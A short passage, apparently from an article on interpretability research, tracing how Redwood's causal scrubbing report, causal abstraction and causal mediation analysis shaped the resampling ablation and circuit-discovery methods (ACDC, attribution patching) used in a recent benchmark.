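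The clearest surviving contribution of Redwood's report to the benchmark is the term "resampling ablation", which Mueller and colleagues credit to it. They also cite the report among several studies that argued for giving components only values that they would really take. Two of those studies are older than Redwood's report. They are Geiger's 2021 paper and a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues, which traced gender bias in language models using causal mediation analysis, a method that measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given part of a system. Researchers who swap in activations from another input today may therefore have learned to do so from any of the three traditions.

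The search for circuits is more clearly linked to Redwood. Causal scrubbing inspired ACDC, and Conmy later helped apply attribution patching to connections. An improved version of that method gave the benchmark's best circuits on average. These methods kept the practice of testing which connections matter. Causal scrubbing's more distinctive aim was to test what information each part carries. That aim continues mainly in the half of the benchmark that locates variables, and that half developed from causal abstraction.
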